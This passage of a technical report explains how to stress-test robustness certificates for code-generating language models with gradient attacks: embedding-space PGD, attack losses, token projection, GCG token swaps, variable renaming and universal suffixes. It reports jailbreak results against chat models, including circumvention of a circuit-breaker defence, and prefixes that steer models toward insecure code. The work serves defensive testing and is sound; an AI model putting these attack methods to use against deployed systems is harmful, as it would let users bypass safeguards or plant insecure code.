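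At large radii, an attack that can move every row can change the meaning of the prompt. The docstring of `count_even` contains the word "even", and "odd" may well be one of its near neighbours in the embedding table. If an attack pushes that row most of the way to "odd" and the model counts odd numbers, the model has arguably followed its instructions. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, had a similar concern about code, because disturbing a keyword may change what a program does. Their method, SPACE, moves only the rows of identifiers (the names of functions, variables and classes) and applies the same shift to every occurrence of a name, so that a variable remains one variable. Every occurrence adds to the length of the whole matrix's shift, so if a name occurs nine times and each occurrence moves by 0.1, that length is 0.3.

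An attack that changes only comments models someone who can influence a comment but not the code around it. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (2024) describes such an attacker, who inserts one fixed comment on the line above the point of completion. For `count_even`, the tester could add a neutral comment and perturb only its embedding rows. The clean baseline is then the prompt with the unperturbed comment, since adding the comment may itself change the program the model generates.

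The attacker can also add new rows and leave the original prompt alone. In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues appended free vectors to harmful requests and optimised them without any limit on their size. They left the request itself unchanged because moving it might make the attack overfit and degrade the generated text. Their attacks succeeded on every request for nearly every chat model and setting they tried. The lowest success rate was 99.4%, with a single added vector against Vicuna. They counted a request as broken if any vector tried during the optimisation worked. An added vector has no original position from which to measure a radius, so a certificate for small shifts of existing rows does not cover this attack and cannot be tested with it.

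### Norm and radius

The choice of norm depends mostly on the certificate. The Gaussian certificate in the previous section limits the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the shift over the whole matrix, so the projection should scale the shift as a whole. For a limit on each token's shift, the projection should scale each row of the shift separately, and for a limit on every entry (ℓ∞), it should clip each entry.

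Using the wrong projection can make an attack invalid or needlessly weak. The largest box that fits inside the Gaussian certificate's radius of 0.049 allows each of the 81,920 entries to move by $0.049/\sqrt{81{,}920} \approx 0.00017$. Every point in that box is a valid test of the certificate, but the box excludes shifts that put more of their length into a few rows. An attack that may move each of twenty rows by 0.1 can reach a total length of 0.45, so most of its successes would lie outside the certified radius and would not contradict the certificate.

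A tester who can choose the type of limit has good reason to use a per-token ℓ2 limit, because it can be compared directly with the distance between tokens. A limit on the whole matrix lets the attacker put the entire perturbation into one row, which may move that row close to the embedding of a different word. An ℓ∞ limit is easy to implement, but in 4,096 dimensions even a small one can allow a large ℓ2 change. The table converts between the three limits, using the earlier rough estimate of 1.5 for the distance from a token to its nearest neighbour.

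| Share of the distance to the nearest token | ℓ2 shift of one row | The same shift spread evenly over the row's entries | ℓ2 shift of the matrix if all twenty rows move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.0012 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.0023 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.012 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 0.023 | 6.7 |

A report that gives the radius as a share of the token spacing spares its readers this conversion.

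An embedding vector that makes the model fail may not correspond to any real text. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) defines two distances for a coding prompt: the distance to the furthest variant the model handles correctly with no failure closer in, and the distance to the nearest variant on which it fails. These coincide in a continuous space but can differ for text, which is sparse. For example, if the model passes on one rewording at distance 1.4 and fails on the next at 1.7, with no other prompt between them, then radii of 1.5 and 1.6 cover the same prompts. A PGD attack might still find a vector at 0.3 that makes the model fail. That would refute a certificate for embedding shifts of 0.3 but leave open whether any text causes the same failure. The next section covers converting such vectors into real tokens.

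### Steps, restarts and the optimiser

Starting from zero, $N$ steps of size η can move the shift by at most $N\eta$, so the attack can reach the boundary of the allowed set only if $N\eta$ is at least ε. If the loss is roughly linear over small distances, its lowest value usually lies on that boundary. Ten steps of 0.0005 with ε = 0.010 explore only the inner half of the radius, although a summary might still describe the run as "PGD at ε = 0.010". Paths also zigzag, and an attack that starts at one edge of the set may need to travel 2ε to reach the other. It is therefore sensible to choose η so that $N\eta$ is two or three times ε, and to shrink the step towards the end so that the shift can settle.

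Rounding matters when the radius is very small. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A shift of 0.00017 per entry is little more than one gap, so rounding may erase part of the shift or make it exceed the radius. The tester should store the shift in 32 bits and measure the difference between the original and shifted embeddings as the model receives them.

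Restarts need random starting points within the allowed set, because a start at zero follows nearly the same path every time. If a random start has a 10% chance of leading to a violation, ten starts will find one 65% of the time and thirty will find one 96% of the time. Nobody knows that chance in advance, and for some prompts it may be close to zero. Running 200 steps with five restarts on each of HumanEval's 164 tasks needs 164,000 gradient computations. At a fifth of a second each, that would take about nine hours, plus the time to generate and test programs.

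Any failing point inside the allowed set is a counterexample to the certificate, wherever it appears on the path, so checking only the last point of each path wastes much of this work. Schwinn and colleagues found that when one attack had to work for many requests, the final version succeeded less often than earlier ones. In one of their experiments on single requests, the success rate was 68.5% when they scored only the first attack that produced the wanted opening, and 100% when they counted a success at any point during the optimisation. But if the system samples its programs at random, a long search will find some failures by chance, so the tester should confirm each candidate with fresh samples.

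Schwinn and colleagues compared five ways of taking a step: plain gradient descent, descent with the gradient scaled to a fixed ℓ2 length, descent with momentum, Adam (which adapts the step to each entry) and signed descent. Signed descent was the most stable, and they used it throughout. They did not limit the perturbation to a radius, so the result may not hold for every bounded attack.

The small step with the largest predicted fall in the loss uses the sign of the gradient under an ℓ∞ limit and the scaled gradient under an ℓ2 limit. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, a signed step achieves about 80% of the fall from a scaled step of the same ℓ2 length. If nearly all of the gradient is concentrated in 1% of the entries, which can happen when one word matters much more than the rest, the figure drops to about 10%. A tester with an ℓ2 limit should therefore try both kinds of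 step.

### Choosing the attack loss

Unit tests have no gradient, so the attacker has to run gradient descent on a substitute objective, and each of the usual substitutes can improve while the generated program stays correct.

The commonest substitute is the likelihood of a chosen faulty program. Write its tokens as $\tilde y_1, \dots, \tilde y_m$ and give each a weight $w_k$:

$$J(\delta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k \log p(\tilde y_k \mid E+\delta,\ \tilde y_1, \dots, \tilde y_{k-1}).$$

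Miljković and colleagues let the weights decay exponentially, so that the first tokens count most, because a model that doesn't begin the target sentence will not finish it. For code, this can put the most weight on the wrong tokens. The faulty `return sum(1 for n in numbers if n % 2 == 1)` differs from the correct line in one digit, at about the fourteenth token. With a decay of 0.8 per token, that digit would have 5% of the weight of the first token. The loss could fall a long way just because the model became more likely to write this style of one-line answer with the correct digit.

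Putting all the weight on the deciding token solves that problem, but the loss can still fall substantially without changing the model's output. *You Autocomplete Me*, a 2020 study of code completion, reports that at one point in a file, a completer based on GPT-2 gave 92.9% probability to the encryption mode CBC and 3.8% to ECB, a weaker mode in which repeated blocks of data remain recognisable. Suppose an embedding attack raised ECB to 16% by moving probability from CBC. The loss on that token would fall from 3.3 to 1.8, but a system that always picks the most likely token would still write CBC. A better loss here is the margin, $\log p(\text{CBC}) - \log p(\text{ECB})$, which drops below zero exactly when ECB overtakes CBC.

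Both losses also assume that the model has already written the earlier tokens of the target. If the model would have started with a loop instead, the probability of a digit inside a one-line `sum` is irrelevant. The tester can reduce the risk of this mismatch by using the model's own clean program as the target and changing only the deciding token.

An attacker without a particular bug in mind can lower the likelihood of the correct program or maximise the divergence between the model's clean and attacked next-token probabilities, but either approach may only lead to another correct program. Suppose the clean model starts the body of `count_even` with `return` 90% of the time and with a loop 10% of the time, and the attack reverses these figures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is 1.76, but both openings lead to correct programs.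 Now suppose the attack instead changes the probabilities for the deciding digit from 90% for 0 and 10% for 1 to 45% and 55%. The most likely program is now wrong, but the divergence is only 0.45, so an attacker who maximises divergence would prefer the first, harmless change.

An attack that maximizes divergence can also fail if it starts from a zero shift. Divergence is zero there and can't be negative, so its gradient is zero too. The attack then has no direction to follow and may run for hundreds of steps without finding anything.

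#### Sampling programs and rewarding failures

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, optimise the expected outcome instead of a fixed text. Applied to code, let $r(y)$ be 1 if program $y$ fails its tests and 0 if it passes. The attacker wants to increase the probability that a sampled program fails,

$$F(\delta) = \sum_y p(y \mid E+\delta)\, r(y).$$

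The tests have no gradient, but the probability of each program does. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla F(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid E+\delta)\,\big].$$

The attacker samples some programs, runs the tests on them, and moves the embedding to make the failing programs more likely, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a bug in advance.

A few samples give a noisy estimate. Geisler and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting from each sample's reward the average reward of the others. If one of four programs fails and earns a reward of 1, while the rest pass and earn 0, the failing program's weight is 1 − 0 = 1 and each passing program's weight is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The step makes the failing program more likely and the passing ones less likely.

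If all four pass, all the weights are zero and the attack has no direction to move in. This will usually happen with a reliable model. If the model fails 1% of the time, four samples include a failure only 4% of the time. Geisler and colleagues add a small constant to the baseline so that the attack still moves away from the current answers. They also draw only one of their samples at random. The others are a target text written in advance, the model's most likely answer and, once the attack has found one, a harmful answer.

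This choice accounts for most of the gain. They tested the objective on requests that chat models should refuse, with a judge model supplying the reward. With an attack that swaps tokens in a suffix, the fixed target succeeded on 35% of requests against Llama 3 8B. Adding a random sample made almost no difference. Including harmful answers already found raised the rate to 56%, and adding the most likely answer raised it to 73%. With PGD, the success rate rose from 57% to 69% on the same model, from 54% to 84% on Gemma 1.1 7B, and only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2 7B. These results are encouraging for code models but don't test the objective on them directly, and their version of PGD moves mixtures of real tokens, not free embeddings.

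They also show that a fixed target can be misleading. In one example, the attack gave the target opening a probability above 60%, but Gemma then completed the answer harmlessly. Against a Llama 3 model with a defence called circuit breakers, the attack succeeded 2% of the time with the fixed target and 23% with the sampled objective, so testing with only the fixed target would have made the defence look nearly perfect.

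The rewards in their experiments were almost always close to 0 or 1, which gives little guidance, so they also scored the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each answer. Partial programs usually don't run, so for code the share of failed tests could serve as a graded reward instead, at least when the test suite has more than a few cases.

Even this objective can improve without producing a counterexample. If the failure rate of `count_even` rises from 1% to 40%, the most likely program may still be correct, and most samples still are. The reward can also count a program as a failure only because it was cut off. Geisler and colleagues cut answers off at 128 tokens during the attack to save time. With unit tests, the same limit would make long programs fail because they are unfinished, and the attack would be rewarded for producing them.

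If the certificate covers a system that adds noise, the attacker should average the gradient over several noisy copies of the prompt embeddings at each step, whichever loss they use. Otherwise the attack may find a weak spot so narrow that the noise usually moves the embeddings out of it.

### What gradient methods have done to code models

Most of the published work is now dated, and much of it was not meant to test certificates. In 2022, Li and colleagues used PGD in SPACE, a method for training models that classify, search or answer questions about code. At each training step, SPACE looks for a harmful shift in the identifiers' embeddings and trains the model to answer correctly despite it. On a dataset of C functions with and without defects, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.0% for CodeBERT and from 64.1% to 66.1% for GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also uses the program's data flow.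 Li and colleagues ran each experiment once.

They then attacked GraphCodeBERT by renaming identifiers. The strongest attack succeeded on 77.0% of the functions that the ordinary model had classified correctly. Training with SPACE lowered this rate to 65.9%, and training with random shifts of the identifiers lowered it to 69.5%. Random shifts therefore achieved about two thirds of SPACE's improvement without any search for the worst shift, and about half of it against the other two attacks.

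The shifts were also tiny. For defect detection, SPACE takes three steps of length 0.0005, so the published algorithm can't shift any identifier by more than 0.0015, whatever the radius. Renaming a variable almost certainly moves its embedding much further, so the protection against renaming must come from some general effect of the training, which never covered those distances. Three short steps may be enough for training, but they would be a very weak test of a certificate.

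*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) showed how strongly continuous vectors can steer a code generator. Its system, SVEN, keeps the model's weights fixed and learns two prefixes, one that makes the model write more secure code and one that makes it write less secure code. The prefixes supply internal states at every layer, rather than token embeddings. For a model with 2.7 billion parameters, they contain roughly 2.7 million numbers, over thirty times as many as the embedding of `count_even`.

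He and Vechev trained on 803 security fixes, each with the code before and after the repair. Their loss has three parts. The first trains each prefix to raise the probability of its own kind of code, secure or vulnerable. The second trains each prefix to give its own kind a higher probability than the other prefix does. Both apply only to the code that the repair changed. The third applies to the unchanged code and keeps the next-token probabilities close to those of the original model, so that the programs still work. Treating all the code alike gave the worst results of the options they tried, which supports weighting an attack loss toward the tokens that decide the outcome.

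They measured security on 18 programming scenarios, using the analysis tool CodeQL and excluding programs that did not compile or parse. The 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model wrote secure code 59.1% of the time. The secure prefix raised this to 92.3%, and the insecure prefix lowered it to 36.8%. With the insecure prefix, pass@1 on HumanEval fell only from 14.0% to 12.5%, so ordinary functional tests would hardly have revealed the change. Comments stating that the code was secure or vulnerable had no such effect. On four types of weakness absent from the training data, the insecure prefix lowered the rate of secure code only from 53.4% to 44.7%.

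SVEN does not limit its changes to a radius, so its success does not contradict any certificate for small shifts. It shows that an attack can damage security while leaving most functionality intact, and a tester who runs only unit tests would miss the damage. Security checkers can also be wrong. He and Vechev found one false alarm and one missed flaw in CodeQL's official queries. An attack that uses such a tool as its reward may end up triggering the false alarms, so someone should read a sample of the programs it reports. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) examines the secure prefix as a defence, which the section on fixed pools of edits covers.

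Earlier white-box attacks on code models mostly worked with tokens. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024) describes a method by Srikant and colleagues that applies PGD to two sets of variables, one for which positions to change and one for what to put there. Both can take fractional values during the search, which makes gradients possible. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) objects that the resulting substitutes need not look natural, and that attackers rarely have the weights of a deployed model. The second objection matters little when developers test their own certificate. A certificate about prompts does not cover attacks that change the model's weights, such as the poisoning that made the GPT-2 completer suggest ECB with a probability of 100% in the example above.

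*Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) reports that research was moving towards attacks that need only a model's inputs and outputs. That may explain why gradient attacks on the prompt embeddings of current open-weight code generators appear to be rare. Tai included one as a stress test in a 2026 study, the source of the worked example near the end of this report. That attack targets an information bound rather than the pass rate.

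## Turning perturbed embeddings back into valid prompts

A PGD attack produces a matrix of embeddings that almost never corresponds to any text. This matrix can still refute a certificate for embedding shifts. To refute a certificate for text edits, the tester needs a prompt that is within the permitted number of edits and on which the certified property fails. If users can only send text, a developer might want such a prompt for either kind of certificate, to learn whether any user could trigger the failure.

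The simplest way to get a valid prompt is to attack the embeddings and then replace each vector with a real token. The attacker can also optimise mixtures of tokens and push each mixture towards a single token, or swap real tokens from the start and use the gradient only to choose the swaps.

### Replacing each vector with the nearest token

Write $e_t$ for the embedding of token $t$. Token projection replaces a perturbed vector $v$ with the token

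$$t^* = \arg\min_t \|v - e_t\|.$$

Suppose that embeddings had only two entries, and that PGD with a radius of 0.30 shifted the word `even` in the docstring of `count_even` by $(-0.10, -0.28)$, from $(1.2, 0.4)$ to $(1.10, 0.12)$. The model now writes a function that counts odd numbers. The nearby tokens are as follows:

| Token | Embedding | Distance from the shifted vector |
|---|---|---|
| `even` | (1.2, 0.4) | 0.30 |
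| `Even` | (1.0, −0.8) | 0.93 |
| `odd` | (0.4, 1.2) | 1.29 |

The nearest token is `even`, so the projection restores the original embedding exactly. The model receives the clean prompt and writes the correct function.

A shift in the same direction would need a length of 0.62 to make `Even` the nearest token. In two dimensions, many directions lead to another token within a fairly short distance, but in 4,096 dimensions hardly any do. Under the first section's rough assumptions (independent entries and a vocabulary of 130,000), a shift in a random direction would need a length of nearly 20, about fifteen times that of the token's own vector, to make any other token the nearest. PGD doesn't pick directions at random, but nothing in its loss steers it towards tokens either.

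The algebra shows what projection does to the gradient's advice. A vector that started at token $a$ and moved by $\delta$ is closer to token $b$ than to $a$ only if

$$\delta \cdot (e_b - e_a) > \tfrac{1}{2}\|e_b - e_a\|^2.$$

If the attacker took a single gradient step, $\delta = -\eta g$, this becomes

$$-g \cdot (e_b - e_a) > \frac{\|e_b - e_a\|^2}{2\eta}.$$

The left side is the fall in the loss that the gradient predicts for swapping $a$ for $b$. Projection makes the swap only if this fall exceeds a penalty for distance, and when $\eta$ is small, the penalty is too large for any token to be swapped in. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) had already objected in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* that mapping back to the nearest neighbour does not guarantee the best step.

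Zhang and colleagues tried hard to find a vector that still worked after projection. Their vector was an extra row, so it had no original token to return to, but projection still returned the attack loss to about its value before optimisation. They then trained a second vector from a different random start and tested points on the straight line between the two. Points near both ends of the line worked before projection, but none of the tested points worked after it, including the ends themselves.

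They also added Gaussian noise during the optimisation, so that the vector would have to work over a wider region. The optimisation still converged when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 per entry, ten times the spread of the model's own embedding table. Noise of that size has a length of about 12.8, yet the projected vector still failed. One possible explanation is that nothing in their procedure limited the vector's length. The optimisation could make the noise relatively small by lengthening the vector, which would also move it further from every token.

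Projecting every 300 steps didn't help, because the loss recovered after each projection and then jumped again at the next. Trying two other distance measures, reducing the dimension before projecting, and using ten vectors instead of one didn't help either. In the end they overwrote one token's row in the embedding table with their vector, which changes the model and leaves the projection problem unsolved. The projection experiments used one model and one goal, endless reasoning, and show only that the nearest tokens fail. Some other text might still have the same effect as the vector.

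*K-PGD*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 ICLR conference, projects after every step and sorts the vocabulary into clusters so it searches only a few of them. It calls a search of the full vocabulary infeasible for large models, which seems exaggerated. For `count_even` and a model with seven billion parameters, the full search takes about 11 billion multiplications, compared with about 140 billion for one forward pass. In one test on GPT-2 text classifiers, the clustered version succeeded 85.5% of the time and the exact version 61.5%. But the clustered version also changed more than twice as many tokens, which may explain its higher success rate better than the projection does.

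### Optimising mixtures of tokens

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, let each position in the prompt hold a mixture of tokens. Position $i$ has a weight $p_{ib}$ for every token $b$ in the vocabulary. The weights can't be negative and sum to 1, and the model receives the weighted average

$$\sum_b p_{ib}\, e_b.$$

A real prompt has all the weight on one token at each position. PGD now changes these weights rather than the embedding, so the attack on `count_even` has 20 × 130,000 = 2.6 million variables instead of 81,920.

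After a gradient step, some weights may be negative and the sum may no longer be 1. A first projection returns the weights to the set of valid weights (the simplex) by subtracting the same constant from every weight and setting any negative results to zero. For example, if a step leaves four tokens with weights $(0.8, 0.5, 0.1, -0.2)$, the constant is 0.15 and the result is $(0.65, 0.35, 0, 0)$. This removes many tokens from the mixture.

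A second projection limits how evenly the weights may be spread across tokens. It uses the Gini index, $1 - \sum_b p_{ib}^2$, a form of entropy that is zero for a single token and 0.5 for two equally weighted tokens. The mixture above has an index of 0.455. If the limit is 0.32, the projection moves the weights away from the even split until they reach $(0.80, 0.20)$. Geisler and colleagues tighten the limit gradually at first and then vary it in cycles.

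After every step, the attack also picks the token with the largest weight at each position, computes the loss for that sequence of real tokens, and keeps the best sequence so far. The final result is therefore scored on real tokens rather than on a mixture. Additional variables let the attack gradually add or remove tokens to change the length of the text.

For one prompt, the number of tokens with nonzero weight fell from about 65,000 to about 10 per position. The benefit of the entropy limit is less clear. Together with the variable length, it lowered the average loss from 0.092 to 0.078, but the standard errors were 0.014 and 0.009, so the difference could be due to chance. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of their improvement over an earlier gradient method to the choice of relaxation. They also report that the attack sometimes needs many steps to find a better real prompt, and that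 effective prompts seem much harder to find than effective mixtures. The gap between vectors and text therefore remains, but this attack measures it at every step rather than only at the end.

### Swapping tokens by gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, evaluates only real tokens. It uses the gradient to decide which swaps are worth trying:

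```
repeat N times:
    compute the gradient g of the loss at the current prompt
    for each editable position i, which now holds token a:
        score every token b by g[i] · (e[b] - e[a])
        keep the k tokens with the lowest scores
    make B copies of the prompt
    in each copy, choose a random editable position
        and put a random token from its list there
    compute the exact loss of every copy
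    continue from the copy with the lowest loss
```

The score is the predicted change in the loss. Unlike nearest-token projection, it does not penalize distance. In the two-entry example, if the gradient points exactly opposite to the shift, `Even` has the best score and `odd` has the worst. GCG would then run the model on a prompt that contains `Even`, whereas projection went back to `even` and stopped.

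Gradient predictions are reliable only for small moves, and a swap usually moves a row by more than 1, so the algorithm computes the exact loss for each copy. If all twenty tokens of `count_even` are editable, there are 2.6 million possible single swaps. One backward pass ranks them all, and the model then processes only $B$ of the resulting prompts. In the published version, the best copy replaces the current prompt even if its loss is higher, so a tester should also store the best prompt found so far.

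An older method, AutoPrompt, picks one position first and tries replacements only there, which makes it much less effective than GCG with the same number of copies per step. When Zou and colleagues tried to make a chat model produce 100 specified harmful strings, GCG succeeded on 88 and AutoPrompt on 25. A method called PEZ, which projects to real tokens before each run of the model, produced none of them.

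Geisler and colleagues also compared GCG with their mixture attack on another task, getting the chat model Vicuna to comply with requests it should refuse. After 60 seconds per prompt, the mixture attack succeeded on 87% of requests and GCG on 83%. The test used only 100 requests, so the four-point difference could easily be chance, and half of the requests had also been used to tune the mixture attack. The mixture attack took 28 steps per second and GCG took 0.3, or about 18 steps in a minute. But the mixture attack ran on 25 prompts at once, and its speed was calculated by dividing the running time among them, so a tester with a single prompt would not get the full benefit. Neither comparison involved code, so it makes sense to run both attacks on a code model.

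Neither method limits how far the adversarial text can drift from its starting point, because a jailbreak suffix can be anything. A certificate for up to $r$ token edits does set a limit, so a tester using GCG can compare each copy with the original prompt and discard any that differs in more than $r$ places. Changing the same position a second time doesn't add to the count.

### Which edits to a code prompt are valid

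A token sequence with a low loss is a valid prompt only if its text tokenises back to the same tokens. For example, GCG might put the token `num` directly before `bers`. The tokenizer may convert the resulting text, `numbers`, to a single token, in which case the model receives one embedding where the attack optimised two. The tester should convert each candidate to text, tokenise it again, and compare the new token IDs with the original ones. A candidate that fails this check might still break the certified property, but the tester then needs to recompute its loss and edit count from the new tokens.

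The edited prompt also has to describe the same task. Replacing `even` with `odd` leaves valid Python but changes the task. A program can't reliably detect such changes in meaning, so a person or a second language model has to read the successful prompts. Some certificates cover every substitution regardless of meaning, including this one. How to judge the result then depends on whether the certified property refers to the original tests.

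Any code in the prompt must still parse and behave as before. Some edits that look harmless cause problems:

- Renaming the function makes every test fail if the tests still call `count_even`.
- Renaming the parameter `numbers` to `values` is safe if the tests pass the list by position, and breaks them if they call `count_even(numbers=[1, 2, 4])`.
- Renaming the parameter to `sum` leaves valid Python, but it hides the built-in function of that name. The earlier solution, `return sum(1 for n in ...)`, would then try to call a list and crash.

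The last edit is debatable, because a careful programmer could still solve the task with a loop. The threat model should specify whether such edits count. HumanEval supplies a correct solution for each task, so the tester can check the first two edits by renaming the variables in that solution in the same way, attaching it to the edited prompt and running the tests. If the correct solution fails, the edit has broken the task, and the model's failure is not evidence that it lacks robustness.

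Not every crash should be discarded, though. If the parameter is now `values` but the docstring still mentions "the numbers", the model may write a loop over `numbers`. That crash is the model's mistake, and a certificate for renamings should cover it.

### Renaming variables and adding dead code

Attacks on code models used gradient-ranked swaps several years before GCG, but only for edits that can't change what a program does. Yefet and colleagues' method, DAMP, either renames one variable or declares an unused one. It computes the gradient for the name, takes the highest-ranked names, checks that they don't clash with existing ones, runs the model on each, and repeats. A single renaming alters the input everywhere the variable occurs.

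Their main target was code2vec, a 2019 model that guesses the name of a Java method from its body. In one example, code2vec recognised a sorting method with 98.5% confidence. After DAMP renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, code2vec named the method "contains" with even higher confidence, although the method still sorted its input. Of the methods that code2vec had named correctly, it still named 6% correctly when DAMP renamed a variable and 22% when DAMP added an unused one. Yefet and colleagues suggest that adding an unused variable does less damage because it affects only a small part of the code.

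Random renaming, with the same number of attempts, left 34% of the predictions unchanged. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, choosing names by how often they occur with each label in the training data worked better than using the gradient for four of the ten labels tested.

In a second task, closer to code completion, a model had to fill a blank in a C# program with the right variable. DAMP renamed an unrelated variable, sometimes one in a different method. One graph-based model kept its correct choice 58% of the time, versus 96% when the attacker changed the name's characters at random. For a newer model, the figures were 84% and 96%. Each successful attack put a real bug into a program that still compiled.

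DAMP works on one variable at a time. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, also optimise where to make the edit. They list the places where a harmless edit is possible, such as a local variable or a gap where a `print` statement could go. For a program $P$ they write

$$P' = (1-z)\cdot P + z\cdot u,$$

where $z$ is 1 at the places to change and 0 elsewhere, and $u$ gives the new token for each place. At most $k$ places may change. After running PGD on fractional values of $z$ and $u$, they treat the final values as probabilities from which to draw an actual program. The limit $k$ makes this formulation a natural test for a certificate that covers a stated number of renamings, like the one for CodeBERT in the section on stating certificates.

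Srikant and colleagues attacked a model that predicts the names of Python functions, and measured the share of correctly predicted name tokens that the attack made wrong. With one edit, optimising the token but placing it at random gave a success rate of 19.9%. Optimising the place as well raised this to 23.2%, and averaging the loss over small random changes to $u$, which makes the loss smoother, raised it to 30.3%. With five edits, the full method reached 51.7%, compared with 37.5% for optimised tokens in random places. They call the averaging randomized smoothing, but here it strengthens the attack and does not provide a certificate.

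When they chose both the place and the token at random, the success rate was zero, whereas random names succeeded two thirds of the time on code2vec. The two experiments used different models and measures of success. Yefet and colleagues also gave the random method several attempts per program, which may explain part of the gap. How much the gradient adds therefore depends on the model, and a tester can only find out by giving a random search as many attempts as the gradient attack.

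An attacker may not need gradients. Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly (2021) found in *STRATA* that tokens with longer embedding vectors have more influence on the predictions of code2seq, another model that names methods. Vector length rises with a token's frequency in the training data, except among the most common tokens. Their attack picks a random local variable and replaces its name with a token repeated five times, choosing either a token with a long vector or a frequent one. The frequency-based version doesn't need access to the model's weights.

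Choosing by vector length reduced the model's F1 score, which measures how well it recovers the words of the name, to 74.4% of its original value, and choosing by frequency reduced it to 77.2%. Another group's gradient-based renaming attack reduced the score only to 93.9%, though the group's strongest attack, which picks the most damaging of several kinds of edit, reduced it to 59.4%. The two groups trained their models separately, so small differences between these figures mean little.

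Much of the effect comes from the repetition. In a related test that included only methods with a local variable, the clean F1 score was 0.369. A single token with a long vector lowered it to 0.362, a random token repeated five times lowered it to 0.310, and a long-vector token repeated five times lowered it to 0.214. Code2seq adds up the vectors of the first five parts of a name, so repeating a part multiplies its influence. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, and many transformers rescale these vectors before processing them, so the trick may work less well on current code models. Springer and colleagues expect the link between frequency and vector length to hold more widely, but they tested only code2seq. Trying a few hundred frequent tokens as variable names takes little compute, and if one of them breaks a prompt that the gradient search failed to break, the search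 was too weak to support the certificate.

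## Optimising one suffix for all prompts

The token swaps in the previous section produce a separate edit for each prompt. A universal suffix is a single string that the attacker optimises over many prompts and then appends to every prompt, including those not used in the search. The attacker could deliver it through a plug-in that adds the same comment to everything a programmer sends to a completion service.

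### The average loss over many prompts

Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the training prompts, and write $x_i \oplus s$ for prompt $i$ with the string $s$ appended. Each prompt has an attack loss $J_i$, which is low when the attack is going well. The attacker looks for

$$\min_{s \in S}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i(x_i \oplus s),$$

where $S$ contains the permitted strings, for example all comments of up to ten tokens. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, stated this objective for text models, with the average taken over a whole distribution of inputs.

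A suffix suits this objective because it can be added to prompts of different lengths. A shift of the twenty rows of `count_even` can't be applied to a prompt with fifty tokens, but the same ten extra tokens can follow either prompt. In code, the suffix usually has to be inside a comment, since loose text after the docstring of `count_even` would be a syntax error.

Choosing a target is harder for a code model than for a classifier, where one wrong label can serve for every input. The faulty line that breaks `count_even` makes no sense in a function that sorts names. The tester can give each prompt its own target, such as the model's clean program with one deciding token changed. The same insecure function call can appear in many programs, so a universal suffix is probably more likely to cause one particular security flaw than wrong answers in general.

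Averaging the loss also lets a single prompt dominate. Suppose the loss is the correct token's score minus the faulty token's, so it is negative when the faulty token scores higher. On four prompts, one suffix gives losses of −6, 1, 1 and 1, and another gives −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The first has the lower average (−0.75 against −0.25) but succeeds on only one prompt, while the second succeeds on three. If the tester raises every loss below −0.5 to −0.5 before averaging, the averages become 0.625 and −0.25, and the second suffix has the lower one.

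### Comparison with the worst case for each prompt

Let $f_i(s)$ be 1 if the certified property fails for prompt $i$ with suffix $s$, and 0 if it holds. No suffix can do more damage to a prompt than the suffix that is worst for that prompt. Averaging over the prompts gives

$$\max_{s \in S}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(s)\ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{s \in S} f_i(s).$$

The left side is the best universal attack, which uses the same string for all prompts, and the right side is the best per-prompt attack, which can use a different string for each prompt.

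A universal attack can break far fewer tasks than a per-prompt attack. Suppose there are four tasks and an attacker has three strings. The first string breaks tasks 1 and 2, the second breaks task 3, and the third breaks task 4. The best universal attack breaks half of the tasks, while the per-prompt attack breaks all four. With 164 tasks, each vulnerable only to its own string, a universal attack would break one task and a per-prompt attack would break them all.

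A failed universal attack is therefore weak evidence for a certificate that covers each prompt separately. Proving that no string in $S$ breaks any prompt would establish the per-prompt claim. But a search that minimises the average loss can easily miss a string that breaks only one prompt, because a string that slightly lowers the loss on all the others may have a lower average.

A successful universal attack refutes the per-prompt certificate for every prompt on which the suffix works, and other people can check this without computing a gradient. They only have to append the suffix, run the certified system and run the tests. The suffix must lie within the threat model. Ten appended tokens count as ten insertions, plus any for the comment marker and the line break, so they can test an edit-distance certificate only if its radius is at least the total number of insertions. Certificates for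 renamed variables or small shifts of existing embeddings don't cover appended text.

The inequality holds for the best possible attacks, but real searches can reverse it. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacks Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for the answers to a fixed question about a text instead of writing a reply. Across nine datasets, a separate search for each document changed Jev's answer for 32% of the documents. One suffix per dataset, found on ten documents, changed it for 43% of other documents. On one dataset, the separate searches changed the answer for 5% of documents and the shared suffix changed it for 63%.

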